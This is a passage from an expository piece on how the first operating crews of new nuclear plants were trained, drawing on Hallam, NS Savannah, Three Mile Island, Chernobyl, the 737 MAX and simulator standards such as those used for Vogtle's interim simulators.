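|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 144 hours | 80 hours | 224 hours | Cold license |
| Second | 180 hours | 120 hours | 300 hours | Hot license |
| Third | 192 hours | 120 hours | 312 hours | Hot license |

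A hot license is one an operator earns at a running plant. Atomics International also gave the first session's practice as about 90 hours, so that session's total could be 234 hours. On either figure, the people who had to be ready first received the least instruction, at least a quarter less than those in the third session. They covered a condensed version of much the same material in four-hour classes over about seven weeks.

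The lectures covered each of the plant's systems, from the control rods to the fire protection, and then its procedures for startup, shutdown and emergencies. For homework, the trainees read the safety report, the operating limits and several multivolume manuals on operation, maintenance and testing. During the practical training, a qualified instructor checked each trainee on important procedures using the plant's own equipment.

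Fifty-two people earned licenses, 30 from the power company and 22 from Atomics International. Atomics International did not report how many candidates failed, so the figure says little about how hard the examination was. The power company's 30 comprised:

- five shift supervisors, nine unit operators and eight equipment operators
- the plant superintendent, the maintenance supervisor, the reactor engineer, the health and safety engineer and four other engineers.

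The plant's operating limits required only two licensed people on duty while the reactor was running, one of them in the control room. The company wanted more. Hallam shared a turbine with a coal- and gas-fired boiler, and one unit operator ran the conventional side of the control room while another ran the nuclear side. They changed places about every two weeks, so both needed licenses, and so did the shift supervisor. The company also licensed equipment operators so that it could promote them or replace people who left. It included the superintendent and the engineers because it planned to train its own operators in future.

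### The *Savannah*'s pay dispute

The *Savannah* had no such reserve of people. In 1963 her deck officers and engineering officers had a dispute over pay. The engineers had taken much longer nuclear training than the masters, and the deck and engine room were already separate departments with their own ranks and pay. Judges in a case involving the ship's operator, States Marine Lines, described her crew as divided into several classes, like that of any merchant ship able to carry passengers (Leagle).

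The government gave the ship to a new operator, American Export Isbrandtsen Lines, which had to train a new crew. CriticalPast, an archive of historical film, attributes a delay of several months at Galveston, Texas, to a labor dispute involving the nuclear engineers. The ship was also there for reconditioning, so the dispute did not cause all of her time out of service. In November 1963 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisers, wrote in its *Report on N. S. Savannah* (1963) that she had not moved since February and that the change of operator had required "an extensive training program".

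The long shutdown had created an extra training task for the new crew. A reactor contains a small source of neutrons so that instruments can show the chain reaction building up as operators withdraw the control rods. The *Savannah*'s source had decayed until the installed instruments could no longer detect it. A crew that followed the usual steps could have pulled the rods too far before seeing any response. The committee thought it unwise to start any reactor in that state. The project's managers proposed adding more sensitive counters and special startup procedures, which the crew then had to learn. An analyst who assumed that the ship would sail regularly could easily have missed this task.

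The committee also disagreed with the managers about how to train the new operators at the dock. The managers planned to limit the reactor to 30 megawatts but leave the automatic scram at its normal setting of 96, partly so that the trainees would practice the real procedures. The committee did not endorse so large a gap between the power limit and the scram setting. Training conditions that closely match the job can leave less protection against a trainee's mistakes.

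*NS Savannah Hazards Summary Report for 1964 Sea Trials* sets out the plan for operating the ship from Galveston before she resumed her port visits. *NS Savannah Hazards Summary Report for 1964 Sea Trials, Maritime Administration Backup Crew* records that the government also decided to train a backup crew, mostly from the Maritime Administration. A second crew was expensive for a single ship, but it meant that another dispute would not necessarily leave her without operators.

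The dispute is weak evidence against dividing training by role. The masters and engineers had different jobs, and another 18 weeks of classes for the masters would have cost a great deal without making them better at commanding a ship. Deck and engine room also had separate pay customs long before the reactor. But the division concentrated a scarce skill in a small group. Training a replacement through the original program would have taken more than a year, while a ship's owner could find another conventional engineer much sooner.

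An employer can reduce this risk by training more people than it needs for each critical role, as Hallam did, and by agreeing on grades and pay for the new jobs before anyone starts the course. Hallam's arrangement would have been harder to copy at sea. A unit operator at a power station can alternate between a boiler and a reactor because the two jobs are similar, but a ship's navigator and reactor operator do very different work.

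### Roles in today's accredited programs

The industry now divides the work much more finely. The Nuclear Energy Institute listed twelve programs accredited by the National Academy for Nuclear Training, an industry body. Eleven prepare people for particular jobs or groups of jobs, and the twelfth keeps licensed operators up to date. The early jobs match these programs only roughly.

| Accredited program | Nearest role on the *Savannah* | Nearest role at Hallam |
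|---|---|---|
| Non-licensed operator | Steam plant and auxiliary plant operators | Equipment and auxiliary equipment operators |
| Reactor operator | Reactor operator | Unit operator |
| Senior reactor operator | Control room supervisor | Shift supervisor |
| Shift manager | Master, in part | Shift supervisor |
| Shift technical advisor | Senior nuclear adviser, in part | None in the normal shift crew |
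| Instrument, electrical and mechanical maintenance (three programs) | Engineers | Instrument technicians, electricians and mechanics |
| Chemistry technician | No clear match | Laboratory technician |
| Radiological protection technician | Health physics monitors | Health physics technician |
| Engineering personnel | No clear match | Reactor and performance engineers |

In 1960, Hallam's technicians took the same 880 hours of training as its operators. Today an instrument technician takes a separate course in electronics, compressed-air equipment and job procedures, followed by supervised work. The technician spends less time learning how to run the reactor and more time learning about the instruments that the operators rely on.

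The shift manager's course covers some of the same topics as the masters' classes, including emergencies and managing people. But today's shift managers take it after training as senior reactor operators, so they have already learned to direct the reactor. The *Savannah*'s masters learned management with much less technical background, and relied on their engineers for the technical knowledge they lacked.

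The shift technical advisor is an engineering expert who monitors the plant and assesses its condition when something goes wrong. Wegner proposed a similar role after Three Mile Island, with a graduate engineer on every shift. An analysis of the tasks at Hallam or on the *Savannah* might not have identified the need for this role, because the existing crew could perform every listed action. The need becomes clear only when a crew follows its procedures but misunderstands what the reactor is doing.

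Today's programs also teach some subjects across roles. Technicians in instruments, chemistry and radiation protection all learn how to limit damage to the core in a severe accident, in as much depth as their part in the response requires. A chemistry technician has to understand why the control room operators suddenly want a water sample and how dangerous it may be, but doesn't need to know how to operate the emergency pumps.

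## Teaching operators what can go wrong

Atomics International wanted Hallam's staff to understand the potential hazard of a nuclear plant first. The staff also had to know the inherent safety features of a sodium-cooled reactor and how the designers had allowed for safety.

Accidents and safeguards took up about 4 percent of each trainee's time in the first program. The later lectures for license candidates also covered the analysis of the plant's hazards and its protective system. Teaching these together makes sense because a hazard is hard to judge without knowing the protection against it. Sodium can be a useful coolant in a power station even though it burns in air and reacts violently with water. It stays liquid up to about 880°C, so it can carry heat away at low pressure, and leaking sodium doesn't burst into steam the way hot pressurized water does.

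An operator needs three kinds of knowledge about what can go wrong:

- what the hazard is, such as the decay heat that can melt a reactor's fuel after shutdown
- how the system behaves outside normal conditions, when a familiar control or instrument may mislead (a driver used to dry roads expects a car to go where its wheels point, and on ice it may not)
- which protections can fail, and how anyone would notice (a smoke alarm with a dead battery is as silent as a working one in a house with no fire).

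The crews at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and aboard two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed knew that their machines could kill people, but they knew much less about how those machines behaved in abnormal conditions and how their protections could fail.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the *Savannah*'s reactor, also built the one damaged at Three Mile Island. High pressure kept that reactor's cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled the pressure. Normally the rest of the cooling loop contained no steam, so if the pressurizer had enough water, the operators could assume the reactor did too.

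On March 28, 1979, a relief valve on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island opened correctly to let off excess pressure but then failed to close. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

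The pressurizer then misled them in turn:

1. Steam escaped through the valve and the pressure fell.
2. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so water elsewhere in the loop began to boil.
3. The new steam took up space and pushed water into the pressurizer.
4. The level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water.

Emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because they had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling up. Without a cushion of steam, even a small change in temperature can make the pressure jump. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

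The rule the operators followed was sensible for a reactor with no leak. Their instructors had not taught them when to stop following it, and they could not have learned this in practice sessions because Babcock and Wilcox's training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure. The written procedure for a stuck valve didn't help much either. It omitted that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed a second valve behind the first.

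Better training might still not have been enough, because even an operator who knew exactly what to look for would have had trouble finding it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind.

A crew at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, had faced nearly the same problem in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps because the level in the pressurizer was rising. The shift supervisor recalled in Derivan, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, that the plant and its crew behaved almost exactly as at Three Mile Island for the first twenty minutes, and then he realized what was wrong. Someone closed the second valve at about that point. His success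 shows that an operator could work out the fault from the control room, but his reactor was at 9 percent power, so he had far less heat to deal with and more time to think.

Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC investigated. One of the company's engineers warned in an internal memo that at full power the same event could quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, also sent his own analysis to the company and the NRC. Nobody told the other utilities what their operators should do. The Kemeny Commission found that people at several levels of the NRC had raised the problem, but that it "fell between the cracks". GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, reported that the NRC had known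 of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

The NRC's licensing reviews had also dealt mainly with the sudden break of a large pipe, although a 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission said that, based on the study's figures, the country should have expected an accident like this one, since its plants had by then operated for more than 400 reactor-years.

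### Chernobyl, 1986

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, shutting the reactor down in an emergency could briefly make the chain reaction stronger. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, explains how. In it, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its 1986 account of the accident.

Most of the reactor's control rods had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so replacing water with graphite raises reactivity. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite hung in the middle of the 7-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water below it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out, and reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before it fell.

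A full scram took 18 seconds, compared with 1.6 on the *Savannah*. At a constant speed, a descending rod's graphite would have needed about three seconds to clear the water below it, which is a long time when the reactor's power is already rising. The effect was most dangerous when the crew had pulled nearly all the rods out before the scram.

Staff at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor, found the effect in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised to change the design, and the design organization said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. Neither happened, and many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Nobody added the warning to the instructions that operators used.

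The operators also misunderstood one of the rules they did have, which required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought its only purpose was to let them balance the power across a very large reactor. But with fewer rods in the core, the reactor also gained more reactivity when its cooling water turned to steam. The added reactivity raised the power, which made more steam. Operators who know only part of a rule's purpose may see little harm in breaking it when that part doesn't seem to apply.

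Even an operator who knew the real reason for the rule would have struggled to follow it. The computer that calculated the number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The number was also a poor measure of safety, because it didn't show whether the rods were in positions where they could stop the reaction quickly.

On April 26, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl was preparing to test a turbine. The plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of heat, but its power had fallen to 30 and the crew could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they had withdrawn almost all the control rods to compensate. They ran the test anyway. Steam in the core increased as the pumps slowed, the rods went in for a scram, or emergency shutdown, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers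 thought the scram was probably decisive but warned that nobody might ever know for certain.

In August 1986 Valery Legasov, who presented the Soviet account in Vienna, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The advisers largely accepted this at the time. By 1992 they had moved much of the blame to the design and withdrawn some of the accusations, such as the claim that running the reactor below 700 megawatts had been forbidden. But they still condemned the staff for changing the test on the spot when the plant was not in the planned state.

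The advisers also wanted operators to learn what the safety analysis of their plant had found. A reply in Nuclear Engineering International criticized this view on a related point, the crew's use of cooling water close to boiling. It argued that the operators could not avoid this condition, and that a reactor that explodes under unavoidable conditions should be prohibited from operating. This is a strong objection to relying on training alone. Operators who knew about the rods could have kept more of them in the core, which might have prevented the accident. But they would still have been running a reactor whose emergency shutdown could make an emergency worse. Engineers later changed the rods at the other reactors of this type.

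### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

At Chernobyl the warning was lost through neglect. Boeing deliberately left a new automatic function out of its pilot manuals, partly for commercial reasons.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. When the nose was very high, the engine housings produced extra lift and the controls became lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilot corrected the tail with a switch and the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS tilted it again five seconds later.

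In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the lack of information on MCAS in manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

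*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains why the pilots' manual omitted MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without a simulator session. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing staff had noted as early as 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA's training specialists did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists.

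Boeing also had a plausible technical argument. Pilots had already memorized a procedure for switching off the tail's electric motor if the tail moved without their command. The procedure worked whatever the cause, so Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about this particular cause. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely.

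This argument holds only if pilots recognize the symptom, and MCAS made that hard. Pilots expected a runaway tail to keep moving, but MCAS moved the tail for some seconds, stopped, and moved it again after the pilot had corrected it. The bad sensor also set off speed and altitude warnings and a stall warning that shook the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had not included these alarms when it tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator. Boeing had assumed a pilot would react within about four seconds. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

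After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Investigators have disagreed about how much the crew's handling of speed contributed. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors and act only once per event, and required pilots to train in a simulator. The second crash suggests that a written reminder would not have been enough.

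### What training could have put right

Before the accidents, some people knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods and about MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but operators' training did not cover either one. Better training could have corrected that omission. At Three Mile Island, instructors taught operators a rule about the pressurizer that was wrong during a leak. Better training could have corrected this too, since the designer and the regulator had the information they needed from an incident at the Davis-Besse plant eighteen months earlier.

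Sometimes instructors can't warn operators about a hazard because nobody knows it exists. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, reached power and then lost it within a day, although the operators had done nothing wrong. After some hours it began to recover by itself. Physicists worked out that the cause was xenon, the same substance that later built up at Chernobyl. Spare capacity saved the project. The physicists had asked for about 1,500 fuel channels, but cautious engineers at DuPont had built 2,004, which left room for enough extra fuel to overcome the xenon.

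Training can teach operators to notice when something doesn't fit and to put the machine in a safe state while they find out why, even when the cause is something nobody has discovered and so could not be taught. The crew at Chernobyl would have benefited from the habit of stopping when a test departed from its plan, even if they had never heard of the danger from the graphite in the control rods.

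A first crew's trainers depend on the designers for nearly everything they know about accidents, and designers may leave out things they think are unlikely, embarrassing or expensive to teach. An employer can ask the designers for three lists: every automatic action that the operator does not command, every protection that depends on a single instrument, and every unexplained test result. MCAS would have been on the first two lists, and the reactor's chief designer could have put the Ignalina result on the third.

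### Principles and procedures

Trainers have long disagreed about how much theory an operator needs. Forrest Remick, a Penn State administrator, had worked as an operator, a trainer and an examiner. In 1975, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History (1954 - 1994)*, he complained that courses relied on memorization and prepared people to pass examinations rather than to understand reactors. Four years later, the Kemeny Commission concluded that even the senior operators at Three Mile Island lacked the depth of understanding to deal with the confusing situation they faced. In 1981 the NRC staff proposed to test candidates more rigorously on reactor theory.

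The case for teaching theory is that procedures cover only what their writers foresaw. An operator who knows why water boils when its pressure falls can, in principle, work out that the pressurizer may be full while the reactor is empty. The case for relying on procedures is that hardly anyone reasons well with 100 alarms sounding, and a half-understood principle can do more harm than an unexplained instruction. At Three Mile Island, the operators deliberately reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because they misunderstood what the water level meant. The reactor would have fared better if they had left the automatic pumps alone.

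Before 1979, each emergency procedure usually covered one event, such as a broken steam pipe. The crew had to diagnose the event to choose a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. After the accident, the NRC had plant owners rewrite these procedures around symptoms. A crew using them checks whether the reactor is still performing a few essential functions and restores any that it has lost, even if nobody knows the cause.

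At Westinghouse plants, the crew checks six functions in a fixed order of priority:

1. stopping the chain reaction
2. cooling the core
3. removing heat through the steam generators
4. protecting the reactor vessel from cracking
5. keeping the containment building intact
6. keeping the right amount of water in the cooling loop, as shown by the pressurizer.

The level in the pressurizer, which had worried the crew at Three Mile Island most, comes last. To judge core cooling, operators now look at how far the water is from boiling. This takes two readings and a table of boiling points. Suppose the cooling water is at 550°F:

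| Pressure, pounds per square inch | Boiling point | Margin before boiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 650°F | 100°F |
| 1,500 | 596°F | 46°F |
| 1,000 | 545°F | None |

In the last row the water is already turning to steam, so the crew should keep the emergency pumps running however full the pressurizer looks. They can do this without knowing that a valve has stuck open. They must eventually find and close the leak, and the Westinghouse procedures include steps for diagnosing common events. The checks on the six functions protect the core if that diagnosis is wrong.

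This method still requires a thorough understanding of the plant, because the designers have to calculate which symptoms matter and what to do about each. On a new system, they do this without operating experience. The method also depends on working instruments and on symptoms that look the way the designers expected. Boeing's reasoning about MCAS failed because the symptoms did not look the way Boeing had expected.

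### Experiments with unfamiliar faults

Experiments give limited support for teaching operators general theory. In *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task*, Morris and Rouse (1985) had people run a simulated process plant while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar faults. All four groups got basic instructions, and three also got procedures, the principles behind the plant's behavior, or both. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things, but they were equally good at keeping up production and diagnosing unfamiliar faults. People given procedures kept the plant steadier, while learning the principles had no apparent effect on performance.

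A more specific explanation does seem to help. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1984) taught people to use a panel of switches and lights. Some learned the steps by rote, and the others first learned how the parts inside were connected.

| Measure | Learned by rote | Learned how it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn the procedures | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
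| Procedures remembered a week later | 67 percent | 80 percent |
| Use of available shortcuts | 8 percent | 40 percent |

A further experiment suggested that the useful information was which part supplied power to which, rather than general principles. This fits the accidents fairly well. The operators at Chernobyl needed to know that the control rods had graphite tips more than they needed further teaching about fission. However, the participants in these two experiments were not professional operators, and they worked with a panel of switches, not a hazardous system.

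*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) is a study for the NRC of how real crews handled two difficult accidents on their training simulators. Up to 11 crews took part at each of two plants, for 38 trials in all. The crews had modern symptom-based procedures, but in several trials they needed their own understanding of the situation to handle problems that the procedures did not fully cover. Every crew had both procedures and years of training, so the study can't show how much either contributed, but it is good evidence that procedures alone do not cover everything.

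*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye et al., 2011) found much the same problem in Norway, where 14 licensed crews dealt with a simulated tube rupture in a steam generator, which uses the reactor's hot water to boil a separate supply. In the simple version, 13 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke first, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a ruptured tube were missing. Only seven crews succeeded, although they had 25 minutes. With so few crews, the true success rate in the harder version could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent. Even so, the drop is large for experienced crews facing an accident they had practiced, with one important clue missing.

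Surprise alone can have a similar effect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on events such as stalls and engine failures. Nearly all the pilots responded correctly when the events were presented as in their regular tests, but their responses were slower and much more varied when the same events came unexpectedly. An employer who sees a crew handle a fault in a scheduled test may therefore overestimate how well it will handle one that comes without warning.

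Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Two groups of ten pilots practiced handling an aircraft that had become hard to control. One group got the problems in a predictable order, and the other got varied problems in an unpredictable order. The second group did better when the researchers later surprised both groups with a new problem. Twenty pilots are too few to settle the question, and the researchers tested them soon after the training, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage would last until a real emergency years later.

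## Practice before the system runs

Operators who understand a fault still have to deal with it in minutes, with alarms sounding and colleagues asking questions. That takes practice, and a first crew has to get much of it on something other than the finished plant. Trainers have used six substitutes, listed here roughly from least to most like the plant.

| Substitute | What trainees can practice | What they cannot learn from it |
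|---|---|---|
| Mock-up | Finding controls, walking through a procedure | How the plant responds |
| Part simulator | One system or task, such as moving control rods | How the systems affect one another |
| Full simulator | Working as a crew, including in rare accidents | Anything the designers predicted wrongly |
| Smaller or sister reactor | Controlling real fission, coping with real breakdowns | The new plant's size, layout or controls, if these differ |
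| Land-based prototype | Months of shift work on a near copy | Severe accidents |
| The plant's own tests before fuel load | Running the actual pumps, valves and control room | Fission and decay heat |

The order is rough because a substitute can resemble the plant in one way but not another. A full simulator copies the control room, often down to the labels, but a computer calculates how the plant responds. A small reactor has real fission, but its controls may look nothing like the new plant's.

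A mock-up is a full-size model of the control room, perhaps made of plywood with pictures of the panels. It's cheap to alter, so it suits a design that is still changing. A crew using one to walk through an emergency procedure may discover that an operator has to read a gauge at one end of the room while holding a switch at the other. But nothing on a mock-up responds, so the crew can finish the procedure without learning whether it would have worked.

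Part simulators, which the industry calls limited-scope simulators, respond to the operator's actions but leave out some of the plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Plant Licensed Operator Training* (2007) described them as a temporary measure that would let courses start early, though the licensing examination would still take place on a full simulator. The institute's *Operator Licensing Process Position Paper* explained that utilities wanted knowledgeable operators to help build and test the plant, so most of the training had to happen well before a full simulator would exist.

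Trainees at a smaller reactor work with equipment that breaks in unplanned ways, and their instructors remember what happened. Hallam's staff trained at the Sodium Reactor Experiment, where in July 1959 an organic fluid leaked from a pump seal into the sodium, obstructed the flow and damaged 13 of the 43 fuel elements. The operators had kept the reactor running for about two weeks despite odd readings. Instructors at a new plant have no such history to teach from. But power in a large core can rise on one side while it falls on the other, and trainees will hardly see this in a small one. Training at a sister plant of the same size and design avoids this problem, but only if one is already running. When Vogtle's first operators took their examination, none of China's AP1000s had started up.

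Crews can also train on the new plant itself before any fuel arrives. Late in the construction of a pressurized-water plant, the crew runs the large coolant pumps until friction heats the water to about its normal operating temperature. Trainees work in the real control room and deal with real pressure and leaks. The NRC suggests that operators who already hold licenses could keep them active partly by working the controls during these tests. If the pumps stop during the tests, the water cools. Once the reactor has run, decay heat can turn the same failure into an emergency, so instructors have to make sure the tests don't leave trainees too relaxed about it.

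### The Navy's prototypes

The US Navy has gone furthest in practicing on real reactors. Before its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea, the Navy built a working version of the submarine's power plant in the Idaho desert, inside a section of hull. This prototype started up in March 1953, and members of the future crew trained on it. That June the staff ran it continuously for about four days, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic. The generators and a condenser developed faults during the run, which the staff could deal with while no ship depended on the engine. The *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

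A prototype's first crew still has to start it without having run anything like it, but they do so at an isolated site on land, with the designers close by.

The Navy went on using prototypes to train later crews. *Nuclear Prototype Training*, an online memoir by a former submarine sailor, describes six months in 1971 at Windsor, Connecticut, on a replica of the reactor compartment and engine room of the submarine *Tullibee*. The training had three phases:

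1. Five weeks of classes on the plant's design and operation. Trainees had to pass an examination before they could enter the plant.
2. Work in the plant on rotating 12-hour shifts. For four hours a trainee studied or answered instructors' questions, and for the other eight he stood watch in the engine room under an instructor.
3. A final few weeks in which he stood watch on his own.

Each trainee had qualification cards listing what he had to know and do. An instructor signed off each item and embossed the signature with a personal tool to prevent forgery. Trainees could simulate or talk through some practical items. For most items, they had to start, run or shut down real machinery, set valves, or respond to drills for fires, steam leaks and accidental scrams. They also learned to repeat each spoken message word for word so that the speaker could correct a mishearing. To finish the second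 phase, one trainee who wrote about the program had to complete his cards and pass a four-hour examination and a four-hour oral board.

This is one man's recollection, and he qualified on engine-room machinery, while electronics technicians trained as the reactor operators. The Navy next sent him to the *Bergall*, a submarine with a different type of reactor. He could keep his watchkeeping habits, but he would have had to learn much of the *Bergall*'s plant on board. So even practice on a real reactor teaches a first crew some things that are general and others that apply only to that design, and a trainer has to tell them which are which.

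The Navy still trains people on working reactors. Naval Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston (2024) reported that one program, on two moored submarines, had trained more than 37,000 officers and sailors in over 30 years. In May 2024 the unit switched to two vessels with a newer type of reactor, and it expects to use them for another 30 years. It has added desktop and immersive simulators to the course, but students still train on the reactors.

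That program averaged roughly a thousand trainees a year, which spread the cost of a reactor over many people. Vogtle's two new units needed about 75 operators, according to Georgia Power's *First class of Vogtle 3 & 4 nuclear operators pass NRC licensing exam* (2016). A utility is unlikely to build an extra reactor just to train 75 people, although a government or a vendor that plans to sell many copies of a design might.

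Trainees also can't practice the worst accidents on a prototype. Instructors can scram a real reactor to see how trainees respond, but they can't drain the water from its core. Trainees have to practice accidents like that on a simulator.

### How a simulator can teach an error

A plant-referenced simulator reproduces the control room and behavior of one plant and works with that plant's procedures. Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the plant. Physical fidelity covers the position of panels, controls and labels. The simulator must also behave like the plant, so that its readings change as the plant's would.

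A simulator can be good enough for one task and misleading for another. In Babcock and Wilcox's *Reactor Start-Up Certification*, a five-day course from the Atomic Energy Commission era, three students at a time practiced starting a reactor on the company's simulator at Lynchburg, Virginia. On the last day, each student calculated where the control rods should be when the reactor became critical, started it up, told the examiner as soon as it was critical, and brought it to 5 percent power. The examiner also judged how well the student could predict the instruments' response. Utilities preferred not to take a working plant offline for this, and the simulator may well have been adequate for a normal startup. But it could not reproduce the misleading water level at Three Mile Island, so an operator could earn the startup certificate and still learn the wrong response to a leak.

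At an established plant, engineers can find wrong assumptions in a simulator by comparing it with recorded events. If a pump failed last year and the pressure dropped by a tenth in half a minute, the simulator should show the same drop for the same failure. At a new plant, they can compare it only with the designers' predictions. Because the simulator's model comes from those same predictions, the comparison won't reveal a wrong assumption in them.

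Suppose the designers expect a valve to close in 5 seconds and the real one takes 12. Trainees will practice with a 5-second valve until they are confident, and their instructors will mark them as correct. At the real plant, they may decide after 6 seconds that the valve has stuck and start the wrong procedure.

A correct prediction can also become outdated. A simulator based on the *Savannah*'s original design would have shown a neutron signal at startup, but by 1963 the ship's instruments could no longer detect that signal.

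The American standard for reactor simulators is ANSI/ANS-3.5, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018). An owner following the standard runs two kinds of performance test:

- In operability tests, staff run the simulator at steady power and then through standard disturbances, and check its response against fixed criteria.
- In scenario-based tests, instructors rehearse the exact sequence of events they plan to use with trainees or candidates, and check the simulator's behavior as they go.

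Staff record each mismatch as a discrepancy and decide whether it would change what an operator does. The standard covers the simulator but sets no criteria for using it in a course, so a course can still teach operators poorly on a simulator that passes every test. The American Nuclear Society's foreword describes the industry as being "in a mature phase of operation", a description that fits plants with years of records better than a first plant.

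The owner of a new plant can begin correcting its simulator once the reactor runs. During startup testing, the crew deliberately disturbs the plant, for example by shutting down the turbine, and engineers adjust the model wherever its predictions differ from the plant's recorded behavior. But the crew running these tests trained on the uncorrected model. Instructors can reduce the danger this creates by telling operators before the tests which parts of the simulator rest only on prediction, and after the tests what has changed.

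NRC is revising its guidance on simulators. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2026), a notice published in April, invited comments by May 15 on a draft guide that would endorse the 2018 edition of the standard. In June 2026, NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* still listed the April 2011 version of the guide as current. Owners would generally not have to follow the new guide even once it is final, because it describes one acceptable way to meet the rules.

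### Vogtle's interim simulator

At Vogtle units 3 and 4, the operators were ready for an examination before the control room had a final design. The training program received accreditation in March 2012, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *INPO certifies Southern operator training* (2012). The NRC had licensed the plant without a completed control room design, on condition that the finished design met certain criteria.

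NRC's *Charter*, a staff review of lessons from the AP1000 projects, gives the original schedule. In late 2014, Westinghouse would have people run realistic events on a simulator to test whether the control room, procedures and training worked together. The companies building AP1000s in Georgia and South Carolina would then fix any serious problems and declare their simulators plant-referenced, and the NRC would inspect them in February 2015.

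The tests showed that a plant fault could set off so many alarms that operators had more work than the designers wanted. The AP1000's alarm system can receive thousands of inputs, and unless it ranks and filters them, operators may miss the information they need. The crew at Three Mile Island had faced a similar overload in 1979. Westinghouse changed the alarms, but other control room problems remained unresolved, and the simulators could not count as plant-referenced until the control room's design was settled.

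Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for operating Vogtle, therefore asked the NRC in September 2015 to approve its two identical simulators for examinations in the meantime. They already ran detailed models of the reactor and its cooling system. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* describes 166 open discrepancies. The company judged that none of them alone would prevent a proper examination, but that 42 of them together might, and they fell into four groups:

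- Some readings were inaccurate.
- The alarm system gave too many alarms and left out some necessary ones.
- Faults in the rod controls could keep an operator from adjusting the reactor precisely.
- Some equipment outside the reactor system would not run automatically, so an operator had to control it by hand.

The first class was already well into its training, so its members may have practiced with some of these faults and would have had to unlearn whatever they did to get around them. The company and the NRC dealt with the 166 discrepancies as follows:

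| Outcome | Discrepancies |
|---|---|
| Fixed, including all 42 | 61 |
| Irrelevant to the examination, such as printing special reports | 19 |
| Not real faults, usually because the person reporting them was mistaken | 15 |
| Acceptable because another display gave the same reading | 11 |
| Still open | 60 |

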